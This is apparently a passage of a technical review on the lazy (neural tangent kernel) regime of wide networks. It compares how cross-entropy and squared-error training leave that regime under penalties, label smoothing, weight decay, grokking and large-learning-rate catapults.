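Without batch normalisation, this network was most accurate at a β of about 0.01. At large β, accuracy was lower and nearly constant, as expected if those networks stay close to the linearised model. With batch normalisation, the best β was about 10. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 77.37% accuracy with β = 0.3, compared with 76.51% for the standard network. Some runs failed to train when β was below 0.01.

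At the end of training, the scaled logits were of similar size for almost all values of β. To produce the same scaled logits, the unscaled output needs to move only a thousandth as far at β = 10 as at β = 0.01. One network can therefore be lazy and another not, even with the same loss and similar final logits. These experiments used only cross-entropy, so they show how strongly scale matters but not whether the lazy boundary would be different with squared error.

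### Both losses in one sweep

Atanasov and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning under both losses. They divided the network's output by γ, so 1/γ corresponds to α, and small γ makes training lazy. For each γ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, they started from a learning rate of 10¹² and lowered it until training converged, then tried a range of smaller rates.

They drew a map of which combinations of γ and learning rate train successfully. They report that the map depends on the loss but not on the architecture. In the lazy part of the map, where γ is well below 1, the two losses differ in one respect:

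| Learning rate in the lazy regime, up to constants | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest rate that reduces the loss within T steps | γ²/T | γ²/T |
| Rate at which ordinary convergence fails | γ² | γ² |
| Largest rate from which training recovers | γ² | γ |

At γ = 0.001, squared-error training breaks down at a rate of about 10⁻⁶, while cross-entropy training can still recover at rates up to about 10⁻³. Between these two rates, the cross-entropy loss first shoots up and then comes back down, an event known as a catapult. A catapult takes the weights to a flatter region of the loss, where the linearisation at w₀ no longer describes the network. Under squared error, catapults occur only in a narrow band of learning rates near γ². (The next section explains how large steps cause this escape.)

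Over a thousandfold range of learning rates, a cross-entropy network with γ = 0.001 can leave the lazy regime and still train successfully, while a squared-error network diverges. This is the best experimental support for the claim that cross-entropy networks leave more readily, and it doesn't depend on logits going to infinity, because the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. Atanasov and colleagues also derived the wider range from a toy model in which the correct class has a target probability of 0.73, so that the loss has its minimum at an output of 1.

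The two maps in the main text differ in architecture and data as well as loss. One comes from a fully connected network trained on digits with squared error, and the other from a convolutional network trained on photographs with cross-entropy, although Atanasov and colleagues say that the pattern holds across models and tasks. They also measured accuracy, loss and curvature rather than the tangent kernel, and curvature is no substitute for the kernel when the loss changes. In a lazy network, the curvature of squared error with respect to the parameters stays constant, but the curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as the examples become well classified, even if the kernel is frozen.

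The extra range of learning rates could also explain Mori and Ueda's result, since their tuning procedure could have chosen rates for cross-entropy that would have made squared-error training diverge. Testing this would require training the same network on the same local labels with both losses and recording the chosen rates, the final outputs and the change in the kernel.

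## Which training choices can reverse the difference between the two losses?

A wide network trained with cross-entropy stays lazy indefinitely if training penalises the distance from w₀, or if the labels give every class some probability. A network trained with squared error leaves the lazy regime if training uses weight decay or large enough steps.

### A penalty on the distance from w₀

In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the parameters back towards their starting values:

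R(f(w)) + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖².

Here f(w) is the list of the network's outputs on the training set, R is the loss as a function of those outputs, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Their theorem requires R to be convex, with a bounded slope wherever the loss is no higher than at the start. Cross-entropy meets both conditions even with ordinary labels, because its slope for one example is the difference between two lists of probabilities, whose length never exceeds √2. If the width n is large enough, then with high probability the network and its linearised model, trained with the same penalty, differ by at most

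C (log n)^c / √n

at every input and at every time. The constants C and c do not depend on n.

A linearised model with one training example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the label is +1, the initial output is zero and the tangent kernel K equals 1. Without a penalty, the output u grows without limit. With the penalty, u stops where the push from the loss balances the pull towards w₀:

K / (1 + e^u) = λu.

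The push from the cross-entropy loss balances the pull from the penalty at u = 3.4 for λ = 0.01, and at u = 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. Even a very weak penalty stops u from growing, because the push shrinks exponentially as u rises while the pull increases.

The proof for a real network bounds the curvature of the penalised loss with respect to the parameters, which is the sum of three parts. The first is the network's own curvature multiplied by the slope of the loss. It may be negative, but its size is at most of order (log n)^c/√n. The second comes from the curvature of the loss and is never negative, because the loss is convex. The third comes from the penalty and equals λ in every direction. In a wide enough network the total is therefore at least λ/2, so the penalty supplies the strong convexity that cross-entropy lacks.

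The parameters' speed then decays at least as fast as exp(−λt/2), so they stay within a ball around their initial values whose radius is proportional to 1/λ and does not depend on the width. Plenk and colleagues can therefore fix the radius first and then choose a width at which the network is nearly linear throughout the ball.

The bounds are loose. In the one-example model with λ = 0.01, the radius formula gives 200, but the parameters stop at a distance of 3.4. The constant C also grows like 1/λ³ as the penalty weakens, so the theorem then guarantees little unless the network is extremely wide.

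The convexity condition excludes some losses that look harmless. Plenk and colleagues' example is the Brier score, which is squared error applied to the predicted probabilities instead of the logits. With one training example, a target probability of 0.5, λ = 0.01 and an initial logit of 5.5, the penalised Brier score has minima at logits of about 0.98 and 5.24. Gradient flow stops at 5.24, where the model still predicts a probability of 0.995.

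The penalty also gives cross-entropy an explicit solution. At the end of training, the linearised network's logits at any input x are

f(x) = f₀(x) + (1/λ) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ),

where f₀ is the initial function, pᵢ holds the target probabilities for training example i and p̂ᵢ the predicted ones. The remaining errors hold the parameters away from w₀, so the network never fits ordinary labels perfectly. Finding the p̂ᵢ still requires solving an equation numerically, but nobody has to simulate the training.

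### Softening the labels

Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. With two classes and targets of 0.9 and 0.1, cross-entropy is lowest at an output of ln 9, or about 2.2, and rises beyond it. The output then has a finite target, as it does under squared error.

In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study linear classifiers and explain that label smoothing belongs to a family of penalties on the logits that give every example a finite target. Training then gathers the logits around this target instead of enlarging the margins. Near the target, almost any loss with such a penalty is approximately quadratic, so the direction of the final weights depends little on the penalty's form or strength.

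But the parabola can be very flat. At an output of 2.2, the smoothed logistic loss has curvature 0.09, compared with 1 for squared error. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.99, the minimum moves out to 4.6, where the curvature is about 0.01. Weaker smoothing therefore moves the minimum further away and weakens the pull towards it.

When the labels give every class a nonzero probability, Plenk and colleagues prove the same bound of order (log n)^c/√n without any penalty on the parameters. Their proof closely follows earlier ones for gradient descent by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi and by Liu, Zhu and Belkin, and relies on the PL condition, which cross-entropy satisfies with such labels. The loss decays exponentially, so the parameters travel a finite distance, at most proportional to 1/(μk), where μ is the constant in the PL condition and k is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix.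 The proof therefore needs the kernel matrix to be invertible, a requirement that adding the penalty removes.

Adding the same number to all of an example's logits leaves softmax cross-entropy unchanged, so training does not correct errors in that direction. The gap between the network and its linearised model may therefore grow there in proportion to time. This part of the gap does not affect the probabilities, so Plenk and colleagues subtract the average logit before comparing the two models, or fix one class's logit at zero.

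### The kernel of the logits and the kernel of the probabilities

These theorems seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' proof that a wide network with a non-linear output, such as a classifier that ends in a softmax, does not have a constant tangent kernel.

The two results concern different functions. Write f for the logit of a two-class network and φ(f) for the probability that it assigns to one class. By the chain rule, the tangent kernel of the probability at an input x is

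φ′(f(x))² · K(x, x),

where K is the kernel of the logit. The factor φ′ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It equals 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.09 when p = 0.9. As training takes p from 0.5 to 0.9, the kernel of the probability falls by 87%, even if the kernel of the logit does not change at all.

Widening the network does not make the kernel of φ(f) constant. Liu and colleagues show that the curvature of φ(f) contains the term φ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ, which does not shrink as the network widens. They concluded that small parameter changes cannot explain a constant kernel, because f and φ(f) share the same parameters and training path, yet only f has a constant kernel.

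Plenk and colleagues treat the softmax as part of the loss instead of the network. This leaves the loss, the gradients and the training path unchanged, but the question becomes whether the logits stay linear in the parameters. If they do, applying the softmax to the linearised logits approximates the probabilities accurately, whereas linearising the probabilities themselves does not. The logits are also better for judging whether a classifier learns features, because their gradients contain the features and the softmax has no parameters to train.

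### Why the penalty worked better on digits

Plenk and colleagues repeated the digit experiment of Yu and colleagues and found that the kernel stayed almost constant with the penalty, but with label smoothing it changed visibly before it settled. They attribute this change to a small μ, which raises the width their theorem requires.

Another likely reason is that label smoothing still requires the network to reach every target, even along the kernel's slow directions, where the outputs respond little to the parameters. Under squared error with a penalty of strength λ, a linearised model reaches only a fraction k/(k + λ) of its target along a direction with eigenvalue k, and its parameters move √k/(k + λ) per unit of target. For k = 0.0001, reaching the full target requires a move of 100 per unit. With λ = 0.01, the parameters move only about 1, but the model learns only about 1% of that part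 of the target. The penalty should act similarly under cross-entropy, keeping the network lazy partly by leaving the slowest directions largely unlearned.

### Weight decay ends laziness under both losses

Weight decay adds (λ/2) ‖w‖² to the loss and pulls the parameters towards zero. Its effect is easiest to see in the model that Moroshko and colleagues studied, f = u₊² − u₋², with both weights starting at a and one training example. Without weight decay the product u₊u₋ stays at a². With weight decay, gradient flow gives

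u₊u₋ = a² exp(−2λt)

under any loss. The model therefore behaves at time t as if its initialisation scale had been a·exp(−λt), and it leaves the lazy regime once this scale has fallen to order one, at about

t = (1/λ) ln a.

The table gives the two weights for a = 100 and λ = 0.001, with a target of 1 for squared error. These figures come from solving the equations of this small model, not from a published experiment.

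| Time, as a multiple of (1/λ) ln a | u₊ and u₋, squared error | u₊ and u₋, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.03 and 9.98 | 10.27 and 9.74 |
| 1 | 1.27 and 0.79 | 2.79 and 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 and 0.01 | 2.76 and 0.004 |

Halfway to the switch, both weights have shrunk tenfold and the kernel a hundredfold, but the weights are still nearly equal, as they were at the start. By the last row, one weight is almost zero. The logistic model switches earlier, by only about a quarter of the total time, because its output is larger, around 8 instead of 1. If a penalty of the same strength pulled the weights towards w₀, both would stay within 0.05 of 100 under either loss.

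Lyu and colleagues prove this behaviour for smooth D-homogeneous models that start from large weights with a zero output, with a weight decay that shrinks as a power of 1/a. They state the results for times just before and just after (1/λ) ln a. For any small number c, as a goes to infinity,

- at time (1 − c)(1/λ) ln a, the model gives the kernel solution, which is the kernel max-margin classifier for classification and kernel regression for squared error;
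- at some time between (1/λ) ln a and (1 + c)(1/λ) ln a, the weights come close to a KKT point of the problem of fitting the data with the smallest weight norm.

Fitting the data means giving every example a margin of at least 1 in classification and matching every target exactly in regression. The classification proof uses the exponential loss in place of the logistic loss.

The usual proof of laziness fails here because weight decay takes the parameters far from w₀ long before the switch. Lyu and colleagues instead show that the weights stay close to a·exp(−λt) times their initial direction. By homogeneity, the output then carries a factor (a·exp(−λt))^D, which has the same role as α. While this factor is large, a tiny change of direction can fit the data. The required change grows in proportion to exp(Dλt), so it is negligible for most of the time before the switch and then quickly becomes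 large.

With weight decay, networks trained with squared error and cross-entropy therefore leave the kernel regime at the same time, to leading order. Without it, a large enough initialisation keeps a network trained with squared error in the kernel regime indefinitely, while one trained with cross-entropy leaves after a time exponential in a^D. In the one-example model with a = 3, the kernel under logistic loss took about 2.5 · 10¹¹ units of time to double. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the model would leave the kernel regime after about 11,000 units under either loss.

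The late-phase theorem is weaker than the early one because it covers the weights only at particular times and guarantees only a KKT point. The smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU networks, although Lyu and colleagues expect that it can be removed.

### Delayed generalisation

If the kernel solution predicts test data badly and the solution the network reaches later predicts it well, test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. This delayed jump is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 on arithmetic tasks.

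Lyu and colleagues reproduced the delayed jump in test accuracy with addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 97. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs, using cross-entropy, full-batch gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance until it jumped to 100% at around ten million steps. With these settings, 1/λ corresponds to five million steps, so the timing fits the theory.

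Enlarging the initial weights by up to 100 times delayed the jump, and so did reducing the weight decay. Too much weight decay stopped the network from fitting its training data. Without weight decay, the network still generalised, but the change was gradual and took from about 10¹⁰⁰ to 10^10,000 units of gradient-flow time. Lyu and colleagues could follow this change only by dividing the learning rate by the current loss.

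Their squared-error experiment used a different task, filling in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, with U and V both starting as ten times the identity. In the kernel regime the gradient for one entry affects only that entry and its mirror image, so the model fits the training entries and predicts zero everywhere else. It fitted the training entries in about ten steps, but its test error dropped only after about a million steps.

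Together, the experiments confirm that a network trained with squared error can leave the kernel solution long after the training error has vanished, but they do not compare the two losses on the same task.

Leaving the lazy regime can also reduce test accuracy. When the true classifier separated the classes by a wide margin but used all the inputs, the kernel solution of a two-layer diagonal network classified every test example correctly. After the network left the lazy regime, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking.

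Delayed generalisation does not prove that a network has left the lazy regime, because Beck and colleagues also find it in linear classifiers, whose tangent kernel never changes. Their data have d input dimensions, and the feature that separates the classes carries no noise. Logit regularisation reduces the number of examples the classifier needs to generalise from 2d to d. When the regularisation is weak, a classifier trained on between d and 2d examples generalises late. Its weights first move as they would under plain cross-entropy, and the weak regularisation, which favours finite logits, takes a long time to change their direction.

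### Weight decay in very wide networks

The two penalties differ even more in wide networks. Plenk and colleagues cite Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), who showed that with ordinary weight decay the output of an infinitely wide network decays to zero at every input.

A rough calculation shows how weight decay can make zero the best output for a wide network. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width n, a prefactor of 1/√n and a single input of length one, producing an output f requires a squared weight norm of at least 2√n|f|. The weight decay penalty is therefore at least λ√n|f|, which grows with the width. Under squared error with a target of 1, an output of zero minimises the total loss once λ√n reaches 1, at a width of 10,000 if λ = 0.01. Under logistic loss, this happens once λ√n reaches ½, at a width of 2,500 for the same λ.

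A penalty that pulls the weights towards w₀ adds only about λf²/(2K) to the loss, and K does not grow with the width. A penalty of the same strength can therefore keep a wide network close to its linearised model or drive its output to zero, depending on which point it pulls the weights towards.

### Large learning rates

The theorems for squared error assume a small learning rate. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) shows that a larger one can take a wide network out of the lazy regime within a few steps, without any penalty. Atanasov and colleagues later saw this catapult effect under cross-entropy.

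They solve a network with one hidden layer of n linear neurons, f = u · v/√n, trained on a single input with a target of 0. Its tangent kernel is K = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives exactly

f → (1 − ηK + η²f²/n) f and K → K + (ηf²/n)(ηK − 4).

The behaviour depends on the initial kernel K₀:

- Below η = 2/K₀, the output shrinks at every step and the kernel hardly changes, so training is lazy.
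- Between 2/K₀ and 4/K₀, the output overshoots its target by more each time. Once f² is comparable to n, the term (ηf²/n)(ηK − 4) is large and negative, so the kernel falls. When it drops below about 2/η, the output starts to shrink and training converges.
- Above 4/K₀, the kernel grows along with the output, and training diverges.

For n = 1,000, K₀ = 2, η = 1.5 and an initial output of 1, iterating these equations for five steps increases the output's magnitude to about 19 and the loss to 370 times its starting value. The kernel falls to 0.56 at the next step. Training then converges to the target of 0, but the kernel ends near 0.12, more than 90% below its initial value.

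Widening the network does not prevent this, because the overshoot grows exponentially and becomes large after only about log n steps, where n is the width. The classical result that wide networks are lazy still holds, because it applies to a fixed number of steps as the width grows.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, all with squared error. The kernel fell as predicted once the learning rate passed 2/K₀. ReLU networks still trained at rates up to about 12/K₀ instead of 4/K₀, and the best test accuracy usually came from rates above 2/K₀. After the kernel fell, the networks became nearly linear again. In a ReLU network trained on 512 digits, linearising after ten steps reproduced the full network's accuracy for rates up to about 4/K₀. The network had thus left the lazy regime around w₀ and entered another one around a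 different point.

They expected softmax classification to behave similarly but did not test it, because its changing curvature makes controlled experiments harder. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) studies this case in deep linear networks. It finds that whether a catapult occurs under logistic or exponential loss depends on how separable the data are, and that the catapult ends in a flatter minimum than lazy training reaches.

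The same small network suggests why separability matters. For a general loss with slope s, the kernel changes at each step by

(ηs/n)(ηsK − 4f).

If all the labels agree, a single oversized step can take the output far onto the correct side, where the slope is almost zero, so the output stays there and the kernel barely changes. But if half the copies of an input are labelled +1 and half −1, the best output is 0, where the curvature is ¼. Step sizes above 8/K₀ then make the output oscillate around 0, which shrinks the kernel until the oscillation stops.

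This formula also accounts for the wide range of learning rates that Atanasov and colleagues found under cross-entropy. Under squared error, the slope of the loss grows with the output, so each overshoot makes the next one larger, and the upper limit on η does not depend on the width. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so a single step can enlarge the kernel substantially only if η is of order √n. The limit for cross-entropy is therefore higher by a factor of about √n, and this factor corresponds to 1/γ in their experiments.

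### Features that change while the loss stands still

Without weight decay, cross-entropy ends lazy training only once the training loss is very low. Weight decay and modern update rules remove this requirement. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 31 with cross-entropy and tracked the features while the loss stayed at a nearly constant positive level.

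One study rescaled every gradient to a fixed length before each step and added weight decay. The steps then have the same length however small the gradient is, so the exponential tail of cross-entropy no longer slows the weights. By the same reasoning, weights trained with squared error would also keep moving until their gradient was exactly zero.

In 20 runs with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, the training loss varied by less than 8% between steps 4,500 and 12,000, and the network classified every training example correctly throughout. Over the same steps, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of the hidden activity that depends only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

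Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that this can happen at a high loss. For primes of at least 101 and wide networks with specially constructed initial weights, held-out accuracy goes from zero to one while the loss stays within about 0.02 of its value for random guessing, which is 4.6 for the prime 101. They did not measure the tangent kernel or prove that ordinary random weights lead to such a starting point. But the hidden features changed substantially at a loss far above the levels at which plain gradient flow from large initial weights would leave the lazy regime.
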